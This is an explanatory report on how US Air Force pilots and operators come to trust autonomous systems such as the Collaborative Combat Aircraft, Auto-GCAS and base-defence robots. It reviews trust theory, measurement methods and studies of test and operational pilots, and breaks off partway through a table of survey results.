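# Human-machine teaming and operator trust in the US Air Force's uncrewed aircraft and ground robots

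## What is human-machine teaming, and what is the Air Force building?

In human-machine teaming, a person and a partly autonomous machine share a task and each adjusts to what the other does. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and take direction from the fighters' pilots, and it uses ground robots to help guard its bases. The usefulness of these machines depends on how well they work and on whether the people directing them rely on them at the right moments. Researchers began studying this kind of reliance long before these aircraft existed, first with autopilots, ships and factory controls. For more than a decade they have also studied it in military pilots, mostly in work that the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) runs or funds.

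In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 Raptor, a crewed stealth fighter, directed an uncrewed YFQ-44A Fury in flight. The Y marks a prototype; the production aircraft is the FQ-44, made by Anduril. According to the Air Force's account, quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" to the Fury. The Fury's autonomy software then chose how to fly the aircraft to carry them out, performing dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

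In an earlier test from Edwards Air Force Base in California, an F-22 directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that has served as a stand-in for the new aircraft. The directives included flying to waypoints, holding a combat air patrol and engaging an airborne threat, according to Army Recognition. F-22 pilots had begun such work in October 2025, when one of them used a tablet to command an MQ-20 over a Nevada range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The flight a year later used the same approach with an aircraft that the Air Force is buying.

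It is debatable whether "team" is the right word. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, describe a US military vision in which intelligent machines are more than tools, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has spoken of machines as "trusted partners to human operators" (quoted in Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?*, 2020). But Hobbs and Li (2023), writing from AFRL in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, argue that giving AI human qualities such as ethical behaviour sets up unrealistic expectations. They think engineers may never be able to build a "trusted AI" but can design for trusted use. Their wording seems safer, because a Fury has no stake in the outcome and nobody can discipline it afterwards.

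### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from two papers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable to it. The agent can be a person or a machine. Under this definition, trust in a machine is only at issue when something the operator cares about depends on it.

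The word "attitude" is just as important. Lee and See borrow a four-step chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Take a pilot who has watched a drone hold its patrol correctly on ten flights. She believes it is competent, so she trusts it, so she means to hand it the next patrol, and finally she does. Only the last step is reliance, which is what the operator does: leaving the machine in control, or following its advice. (Compliance is the narrower act of following a machine's recommendation, right or wrong.)

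Any step in this chain can fail. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour independently of trust. An overloaded pilot may rely on a drone she distrusts because she has no attention left for anything else. In both cases, inferring trust from use alone would give the wrong answer.

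A machine's trustworthiness is how reliably it actually does what the task needs under stated conditions. An operator's calibrated trust matches that trustworthiness, overtrust exceeds it, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For undertrust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

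Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity, because a person's trust can match a machine's reliability on average and still be wrong in particular situations. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment. Suppose a drone completes 99 per cent of its patrols in normal conditions and 70 per cent when an enemy jams its sensors. A pilot who always expects about 85 per cent might look well calibrated over a mixed set of flights, but she undertrusts the drone in normal conditions and overtrusts it when its sensors are jammed. In combat, overtrusting it is likely to do more harm.

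Lee and See sort the evidence people use to form this attitude into performance (what the machine does, and its record of doing it), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. This could be a problem for aircraft that run on machine learning because, as Hobbs and Li note, the inner workings of a neural network are in effect a black box to its user. A pilot who cannot follow the process has to rely mainly on the aircraft's record, which a single surprising failure damages. However, the research on fragility is largely about relationships between people, so applying it to drones is only a reasonable guess.

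The other founding paper, *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), concerns behaviour. It defines use as an operator voluntarily turning automation on or off, and describes three ways this goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so a pilot's misuse of a drone may result partly from procurement decisions made years earlier, which is relevant to deciding who is to blame.

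False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore base rates. A warning system might catch every real danger and give a false warning in only 1 per cent of safe flying hours. If real danger arises in one hour out of 10,000, that system will produce about 100 false warnings for each true one. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore the true warning.

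People also differ a good deal, in counterintuitive ways. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7 per cent for the others. A general readiness to trust evidently differs from overtrust. They also cite Riley's finding that pilots, who are used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. This is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions about aircrew from trust experiments on students.

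### Degrees of autonomy

An operator's work varies greatly from one kind of drone to another. A pilot in a ground station uses a satellite link to fly the MQ-9 Reaper, the Air Force's main armed drone of the past two decades, while a second crew member works the sensors. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, follows a route that planners load before take-off, while a pilot on the ground watches and can change the plan. In the October test, a person set the Fury a task, and software chose the manoeuvres within it.

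Pilots have to trust something different with each of these aircraft. A Reaper pilot has to trust the data link and the airframe. A Global Hawk pilot has to trust that the planners anticipated what the aircraft would encounter. A pilot directing a Fury has to trust software to respond acceptably to situations that planners didn't anticipate.

Real aircraft do not always fit into one category. On its first semi-autonomous flight, General Atomics' YFQ-42A used Collins Aerospace software to carry out precise commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours, according to Military Times (2026). This was much closer to remote direction than the October flight was, although both aircraft belong to the same programme.

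A separate scale describes how much human permission a machine needs to act. Hobbs and Li describe a human as in the loop when the machine takes no action without approval, on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person monitors and guides it, and out of the loop when it acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. Approving each step suits slow, separate decisions such as planning a trajectory, but cannot work for the second-by-second flying of a fighter. The same aircraft can sit at different points on this scale for different functions. For example, a pilot might only supervise its turns but have to approve any shot. The phrase "human in the loop" is therefore unclear unless it is tied to a specific decision.

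### The programmes, and why crewed aircraft count as evidence

Four Air Force efforts supply most of the evidence on trust, or the reason for wanting it.

The oldest system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's state with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five g, then returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots by 2023 and stress that it contains no machine learning.

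Air Combat Evolution, or ACE, was a DARPA programme that had AI fly dogfights and measured how far pilots trusted it. The dogfights began in simulation and moved to the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt so that experimental software can fly it while pilots aboard stand ready to take over. Much of this AI used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward.

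The Air Force is buying uncrewed fighters, including the Fury, through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. Its base defence effort is smaller and less conspicuous. At Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, for instance, four-legged robots have patrolled since the early 2020s while security staff watch through the robots' cameras.

Only CCA involves uncrewed fighters, and its aircraft have yet to enter service. Operational pilots have used Auto-GCAS daily for years, knowing that it could save them or, if it misfired, kill them. No simulator reproduces that kind of vulnerability, which is part of what trust means. In the crewed programmes, as in CCA, a trained pilot must decide whether to let software act when a mistake would be serious. These programmes are the best evidence available, but they match CCA imperfectly, and the differences do not all bias the comparison in the same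 direction.

| System | What the software controls | Where the person is | What the person stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS | One escape manoeuvre lasting seconds | In the aircraft, flying it the rest of the time | Their own life |
| X-62A in ACE | The flying during a dogfight | In the aircraft, ready to take over | Their own life |
| CCA | The flying of an uncrewed jet within a set task | In another aircraft, or on the ground | The mission, the drone, possibly their own aircraft |
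| Base-defence robot | Movement on patrol | At a security post or near the robot | The security of the base, the safety of people nearby |

Auto-GCAS monitors the pilot and steps in when the pilot is about to fail, whereas with CCA the pilot monitors the software. These are quite different jobs for the pilot, though they look alike to an engineer because Hobbs and Li's general diagram of such safety systems allows either a human or a neural network to be the unpredictable part that needs watching. Supervising a drone takes sustained attention, while accepting an occasional rescue does not, and Parasuraman and Riley would expect misuse when people supervise mostly reliable automation for long periods. Findings about how pilots come to accept Auto-GCAS, and what discourages them, probably apply to CCA better than any particular level of trust does.

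### Where CCA stands in December 2026

The Air Force cleared its first two Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) designs for production in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink named General Atomics' FQ-42 the Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 the Fury, and announced a new production goal (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). The goal is at least 500 aircraft by 2032, up from earlier plans (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The first should enter service around the end of the decade. A second round of purchases, Increment 2, may bring entirely new designs.

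The June awards covered both airframes and mission autonomy software, under separate contracts (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). A software change can make a Vengeance or a Fury more or less trustworthy without changing how the aircraft looks, so what a pilot learned about last year's version may not hold for this year's.

Testing has moved quickly, although a YFQ-42A crashed in April. In July, the Fury fired an air-to-air missile in the programme's first live-fire test. 曾 (2026) identifies the missile as an AIM-120 in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. By November, CCAs running Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, had flown in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The Vengeance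 later fired an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay at a digital target, in a test reported on 1 December (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

F-22 pilots will be the first to direct CCAs from the air. The F-35 and the F-47, a crewed fighter still in development, are to follow, and the Air Force is also considering the F-16 and versions of the F-15. It is less clear how many drones one pilot will direct. The October flight involved one drone. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter.

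Factory capacity may turn out to be an easier constraint than the pilot's attention. Anduril says its line can already deliver up to 150 aircraft a year (The Jerusalem Post, *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*). At that rate, a single line would need a little over three years to build 500. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the aircraft and sensors are connected. He wants the pilot's decisions to be simple and largely intuitive, like using a phone that hides its complexity.

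That would lighten the workload, but it could also make it harder for pilots to calibrate their trust. An interface that hides the machine's complexity may also hide signs that its software is operating in conditions it handles badly, which is when pilots most need to trust the machine less.

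## How can an operator's trust be measured?

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, but they can try to measure it at any point in Lee and See's chain from belief to action. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the methods into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Questionnaires mostly record beliefs and attitudes, behavioural measures record the action at the end of the chain, and sensors record bodily changes that may accompany any part of it. The three types of measure often disagree, so a claim that pilots trust a drone means little unless the reader knows how researchers measured that trust.

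### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire began as work for the Air Force. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), funded by AFRL, set out to base a questionnaire on data about what people understand by trust. Earlier researchers had started from their own theories. Seven graduate students of linguistics and English judged which of 138 words were related to trust and supplied more words in their own descriptions of it. Another 120 people rated how closely each of the 96 words on the revised list was related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people compared the 30 most relevant words in pairs. The researchers grouped the words that people judged similar and turned each group into a statement. For example, "beware" became "I am wary of the system".

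The finished checklist has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven express confidence or familiarity. Researchers can combine the answers into one score or score trust and distrust separately.

This is little evidence for such a widely used scale. Only ten people compared the words with machines in mind, and they were judging automation in general rather than a particular system. The rest were thinking of trust between people, or of trust in general. Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and said it still needed a test of whether people both rely on a system less and rate it lower when it is made worse. Other researchers mostly used the scale without running that test. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019)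 found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, and evidence that it skews answers towards the positive end. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of human-robot questionnaires at George Mason University, judged that the scale met 46 per cent of their guidelines for developing a scale (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). They object that the original paper neither defines trust nor reports any test of reliability or validity.

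McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested this checklist in two online studies with 270 people each, who read short descriptions of AI applications such as a self-driving car. People gave much higher trust scores to the versions that performed better or behaved with more integrity. In the first study, the trust score was also the only significant predictor of whether people said they would use the system, after controlling for age, education and general attitudes. This is decent evidence that the checklist measures an attitude, but the participants never used the systems, so the result only links one questionnaire answer to another. The answers also fell into two groups, trust and distrust, which Jian and colleagues had treated as opposite ends of one scale. A pilot might find a drone dependable and still be wary of it, and a single average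 score would hide that.

In Schaefer's 2016 questionnaire, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, operators estimate what percentage of the time a robot will show each of 40 qualities or behaviours (HRI Scale Database, *Trust Perception Scale-HRI*, 2024). Some of these suit military use quite well, such as following directions or knowing friend from foe. An operator's answer on "function successfully" can be compared with the robot's actual success rate, which is not possible with the 1-to-7 ratings. The overall score is much less suited to this comparison because it also covers whether the robot is friendly, conscious and lifelike. An operator who scores 70 per cent does not necessarily expect the robot to work 70 per cent of the time. The database's reviewers give this scale an even lower rating, 31 per cent, and could find only 11 of the 14 items in its short version.

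Neither questionnaire deals with combat. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that general questions miss what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle, and that the existing scales rest mainly on data from civilians or young service members with little field experience. For the US Army, they wrote new questions asking soldiers to compare an armed robot with a human "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The answers did not form a coherent measure of trust. The questions fell into four groups. One concerned whether the device followed the mission plan, another whether it was dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, since positive questions about trust were negatively related to it. The researchers blame some questions that were confusing or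 asked two things at once, and they plan a revision, so there is not yet a good questionnaire on trust in weapons.

An operator cannot fill in 12 or 40 items while directing a drone, so researchers usually give these scales afterwards. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* points out that ratings given after a task can miss rapid changes in trust, and that memory and the task's outcome can bias them. A pilot whose trust collapsed in the third minute and recovered by the tenth may remember only that the mission succeeded. McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version of the checklist, which is short enough to repeat more often.

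### What operators do

Software can log behaviour continuously without interrupting anyone. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five behaviours that researchers treat as signs of trust:

- complying with a recommendation
- delegating, or handing over a task that the operator could do by hand
- intervening, or taking back control, even when the automation is right
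- relying on the automation, even when it makes mistakes
- responding quickly or slowly to a prompt or an alert.

Operators' behaviour ultimately matters most, because their attitudes can cause a crash only by affecting what they do. But behaviour is a poor guide to trust, because people who disagree about whether a machine is trustworthy can still make the same decision to rely on it, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out. Taking back control is just as ambiguous, since a pilot may do it out of distrust, to keep in practice, or because she has better information.

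Whether an operator checks the machine's advice is even harder to interpret. An operator who trusts the machine may still check if it takes only one click, and where the rules require a pilot to verify every target, checking is evidence only that she follows the rules. Researchers often take checking as a sign of fairly low trust, reasoning that a trusting operator would accept the advice without checking it.

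### A rating given during the mission

The Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) is meant to record an operator's attitude and actions at the same time. The operator keeps a running rating of the system from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust). A prompt flashes in the corner of the screen 30 seconds after the mission starts and 30 seconds after each report, and the operator presses one of three keys to raise the rating by a point, lower it by a point, or leave it unchanged. Operators can also change the rating at any other time. Researchers can match any decision to the latest rating, which is usually less than a minute or two old. A 2025 experiment in an F-16 simulator also used CONS.

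Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) reported the instrument's first full trial in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*. They recruited 31 adults and analysed data from 28, of whom 11 had served in the military and five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. In a simulation of Houston after a tornado, each participant sent drones to find 20 survivors and bring them water, food or medicine. Each flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones over 1.85 square miles and two with eight drones over 3.60 square miles.

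The software also recommended flight paths. Good recommendations gave a drone with supplies a clear route to someone who needed them, while poor ones could send it out of the search area or through smoke that might damage it. The recommendations switched between good and poor every three minutes, but nobody had told the participants this. They could inspect a recommended route before deciding, or accept or reject the whole set without looking at it.

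People were more likely to accept advice unread when their latest trust rating was higher, and the link was statistically significant. Ratings also varied with the quality of the advice, averaging 2.98 in the opening phase of missions that began with good recommendations and 2.66 in those that began with poor ones. This was a difference of about a third of a point on a five-point scale, although the quality of the advice differed quite a lot. First impressions seem to have lasted, since people who started a mission with poor advice later rejected more of the good advice.

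The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Participants inspected 81 per cent of the 841 sets of recommendations. They accepted only 23 sets without inspecting them, and the claim that high ratings go with blind acceptance depends heavily on those 23. The statistical test also treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, which probably makes the link look more certain than it is. Participants filled in Schaefer's questionnaire after every mission, but Hartzler and colleagues do not report how its scores compared with CONS, which would have been an obvious check.

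Trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with how well people did on the mission. This doesn't necessarily count against CONS, because participants inspected four-fifths of the advice, which left their trust little chance to affect the result. Hartzler and colleagues also think the workload was too light. Participants found fewer survivors with eight drones than with four (83 per cent against 91), but they were also searching a larger area, so the number of drones may not be the cause. Neither the ratings nor the responses to advice changed with the extra load.

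Participants also too often ignored the flashing prompt until a researcher told them to answer. Fighter pilots will have no researcher to remind them, and they will have more urgent things to look at.

### Bodily signals

Sensors would avoid this problem because the operator does not have to do anything. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* lists skin conductance, the heart's electrical activity, breathing, brain activity and eye movements as the main candidates. Skin conductance rises with sweating, so it responds within seconds to anything that alarms or excites a person.

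Ranes and colleagues note that the physiological measures they had judged practical for military flying all track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A fighter pilot's heart rate can rise because of a hard turn or an enemy missile as easily as because of doubt about a drone. Without a separate record of what was happening at the time, researchers can infer very little about trust from the reading.

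Gaze is more promising because it can be tied to a particular machine. An operator who keeps looking back at one drone may be monitoring it because she doubts it. In *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, people who looked less at their AI partners reported higher trust. However, they looked back at those partners more often when the surroundings were more complex, so frequent looks could be a response to a busy scene rather than a sign of distrust. Researchers have also tracked gaze and head movements in the ACE flights.

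Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, tried to infer trust from the gaze of Hartzler's participants. They dropped six more people whose ratings had barely varied, which left 22. They split each person's CONS ratings into low and high at that person's median, then trained software to distinguish the two using gaze data from the 30 seconds before each rating. On average, people spread their attention more widely over the screen when they reported low trust.

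Classifying trust at single moments is much harder, and the results for this task do not support the conclusion that gaze can identify trust. The best model had an accuracy of 76 per cent. It identified every case of low trust (a recall of 1.00), and 76 per cent of the cases it labelled low were low (a precision of 0.76). These three figures are possible together only if the model labelled practically everything as low trust. About 76 per cent of the test cases must have been low, so labelling every case low, without using gaze data, would score just as well. The other models did slightly worse than that, with accuracies between 70 and 74 per cent. Adding a pupil-based measure of mental effort did not improve the best model.

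Even these scores came from models trained separately on each person. A model tested on people who were not in its training data performed poorly. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that each new operator would need a calibration session. A squadron would therefore have to collect CONS ratings from every pilot first, so gaze data would supplement the questionnaire rather than replace it.

### Does stated trust predict use?

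Trust questionnaires are useful to a commander mainly if they indicate what operators will do. Two studies from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory are relevant, but both tested Army personnel, so their findings apply to Air Force pilots only by analogy.

The more recent one is by Ranes and colleagues, in the laboratory's report 2026-01. They gave 17 military aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, four tasks to do at once on a computer: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could hand any task to automation, either by switching it on themselves or by accepting a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. The automation was 90 per cent reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 70 per cent reliable in the other two. The aviators answered a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation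 before they began, and the Jian checklist after each trial.

The two questionnaires agreed with each other, but neither predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted prompts. Aviators did, however, delegate tracking and resource management more than the other two tasks, and they accepted more prompts when their workload was high. They used the 70 per cent automation about as much as the 90 per cent automation. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept monitoring it.

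A study of 17 people can easily miss a moderate link, so this result doesn't show that stated trust is irrelevant. It does suggest that the link is weaker than the workload effect, which the same sample was large enough to reveal. The aviators stood to lose only points in a computer task, and their attitudes might matter more if a wrong decision could kill them. Ranes and colleagues also suggest that 70 per cent may have seemed good enough to people with four things to do at once.

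In the earlier study, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Wilson, Long and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether a less reliable machine lowers stated trust. They tested 22 operators of the Army's Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. Each flew an hour-long simulated search with software that flagged enemy vehicles. The software was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other half. The two groups' scores did not differ on the Jian checklist or on a second trust questionnaire.

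Operators with the better software did, however, rate it as more consistent, and were more willing to believe it over themselves when they were unsure. Specific questions may detect differences that an overall score hides, but the researchers asked many questions, and a few answers are likely to differ by chance. Together, the two Army studies come close to the test that Jian and colleagues called for in 1998. Reliability did not affect the use of the automation in one study or the overall trust score in the other.

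The operators came in the evening, most of them after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Among those who reported little fatigue afterwards, trust was only 0.41 points higher with the accurate software than with the inaccurate version. The gap was 1.38 points at medium fatigue and 5.02 at high fatigue. So tired operators seemed to respond more strongly to accuracy, though one might expect them to accept whatever the machine offered. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people save effort by giving up on an aid they have to monitor, but I would not base a crew-rest policy on these results.

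The study needed 34 operators, but pandemic restrictions limited it to 22. They fell into six combinations of accuracy and fatigue, with fewer than four people in each on average.

### Why an average cannot reveal calibration

An average score or compliance rate can hide a lot. Suppose, for example, that a system recommends five targets, and three of the recommendations are right and two are wrong. Correct compliance is the share of right recommendations that the operator follows, and correct rejection is the share of wrong ones that she turns down.

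| Operator | Correct compliance | Correct rejection | Overall compliance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all five | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Follows none | 0 of 3 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Follows only the three right ones | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 60% | 5 of 5 |
| Follows one right one and both wrong ones | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 60% | 1 of 5 |

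The last two operators both comply 60 per cent of the time. Because the system is also right 60 per cent of the time, both look perfectly calibrated, although one gets every decision right and the other gets four out of five wrong. Average trust scores also fail to distinguish them. If each operator gives a 5 to every recommendation she follows and a 1 to every one she rejects, both average 3.4.

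Hartzler's data show the same thing with real people. After inspecting a route, participants accepted 71 per cent of the good recommendations and 26 per cent of the poor ones. If good and poor recommendations were equally common, the overall acceptance rate would be about 49 per cent, close to the rate expected if participants had decided by tossing a coin.

Splitting the rate in two clearly improves it, but it still measures the quality of decisions more directly than it measures trust. The operator who follows only the three right recommendations may have trusted none of them and checked all five herself. Hartzler and colleagues therefore treat a choice made after checking as a response to the information. To assess calibration, a researcher would need to know how reliable the machine was in each situation, how far the operator trusted it there, and whether she checked before acting. Researchers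 also need to report the two kinds of error separately, because rejecting a correct target may lose an opportunity, while accepting a wrong one may kill the wrong people.

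## What did fighter pilots make of a system that can take the controls?

Much of the research on measuring trust took place in simulators or at computer screens, but Auto-GCAS let researchers study the trust of pilots who flew with it every day. The system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" during its development, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from ASASI, an Australian society of air safety investigators. But within about four years of the system's introduction, F-16 pilots trusted it almost universally.

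### What the system does

Lockheed Martin developed Auto-GCAS with AFRL and NASA to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

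Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

1. The aircraft's navigation system locates it on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. The software projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the profile, using a model of the escape manoeuvre to work out when that manoeuvre has to begin.
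5. If a crash is imminent, it carries out the roll and 5 g pull-up, then returns control.

Two arrowheads called chevrons move in from the sides of the head-up display as the danger grows, and the recovery begins when they meet. The pilot can override the system or switch it off. The same upgrade also lets F-16 pilots start a similar recovery themselves, according to The Aviationist's *F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015).

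### Why it waits until the last moment

The designers of Auto-GCAS required it first to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then to avoid impeding the mission, and only then to avoid a collision. Collision avoidance came last because pilots had switched off earlier warning systems over their false alarms, and a system can't prevent a collision when it is off. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep remembers the older system for its nuisance alarms and false calls to pull up. An early or unnecessary recovery by Auto-GCAS would be worse, because a pilot can ignore a spoken warning but not a 5 g pull-up in the middle of an attack.

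To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery too early, the developers asked test pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but these flights led the developers to define it by time. They found that pilots would accept a recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground, and they called this interval the nuisance budget.

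A recovery that starts 2 seconds before that last moment annoys the pilot, and a recovery that starts after it is too late. The software cannot calculate the moment exactly, because its terrain map, sensors and model of the manoeuvre all contain errors. It has to start early to allow for these errors, but by no more than 1.5 seconds in total. At 450 knots, an F-16 covers about 350 metres in that time.

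Given the same figures, a better warning would not have been enough. Niedober and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even a pilot aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A useful warning would therefore have to come at least half a second before the nuisance budget begins, and pilots would find it premature. Automating the recovery removed the pilot's reaction time. Pilots' dislike of interference thus led, perhaps unexpectedly, to more automation.

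Because Auto-GCAS waits before it acts, errors larger than the allowance could leave too little time to recover. The developers designed it to prevent up to 98 per cent of past accidents of this kind, so they expected some to get through. That figure is based on the historical record and may not match how often the system works in the situations pilots meet next.

### Test pilots and engineers

Work on Auto-GCAS began in 1984, but it reached operational F-16s only in 2014, and engineering was only part of the reason for the delay. Test pilots told Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, that combat systems usually got money before safety systems. Some decision-makers still believed that good pilots do not crash. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the services to halve their accidents. A study for the Pentagon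 in 2005–06 found that warning systems had not reduced the rate of crashes into the ground, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS.

Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown the system and had a median of two and a half years' experience with it. They used questionnaires, interviews and observation, including at conferences and meals. Most of the pilots said they would be comfortable with a computer that did the whole job and then told them what it had done, which is level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation. This is surprising because pilots' training stresses self-reliance, but these pilots had already spent years with a system that worked.

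Several pilots said Auto-GCAS would benefit their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves. Such a pilot may have a high opinion of the system and still switch it off. This would be disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's categories, but it would come from the pilot's overconfidence rather than from too little trust in the machine.

Eleven of the test pilots also marked their trust on a graph, with the system's perceived capability on one axis, their trust on the other, and a diagonal line representing calibrated trust. They placed their early trust well below the line and their current trust just below it. Koltai and colleagues interpreted this as calibrated trust tempered by healthy scepticism. However, the pilots rated both capability and trust themselves, and they recalled their early ratings. The graph therefore shows that their trust moved closer to their own opinion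 of the system, but not whether it matched the system's actual performance.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, analysed why 15 test pilots from the same research project trusted the system. Freedom from false alarms came first. The pilots also cited the system's reliability in tests, the chevrons, which helped them anticipate its actions, and the recovery itself, which resembled what they had learned in training. Because the manoeuvre is familiar, a pilot who feels the aircraft roll upright and pull can recognise at once what is happening and why.

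In the parallel study of engineers, Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 people and interviewed 12 of them. Eighty per cent of the engineers chose level 7 for themselves, compared with 65 per cent of the pilots. When the engineers guessed what pilots would choose, 46 per cent said level 7, the most common answer. The engineers placed their own trust slightly below the calibrated line. They said that their trust depended on test data, and that they felt responsible for the lives of the people flying the tests.

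The project's third case study was about managers. Most test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the managers and the engineers, and some said the developers' reputation had raised their trust in Auto-GCAS before they flew it. The pilots were also more willing to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it.

All of these people had a stake in the system, as did some of the researchers. Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author of all three papers, had worked on its terrain maps. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards positive answers and call for a study of pilots who did not help develop the system.

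### What operational pilots thought

AFRL began that study in 2015. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year plan to survey pilots and visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. Joseph Lyons, the AFRL psychologist who worked on the test-pilot study, summarised three years of results in *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021).

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Share who had experienced an activation | Level of trust |
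|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
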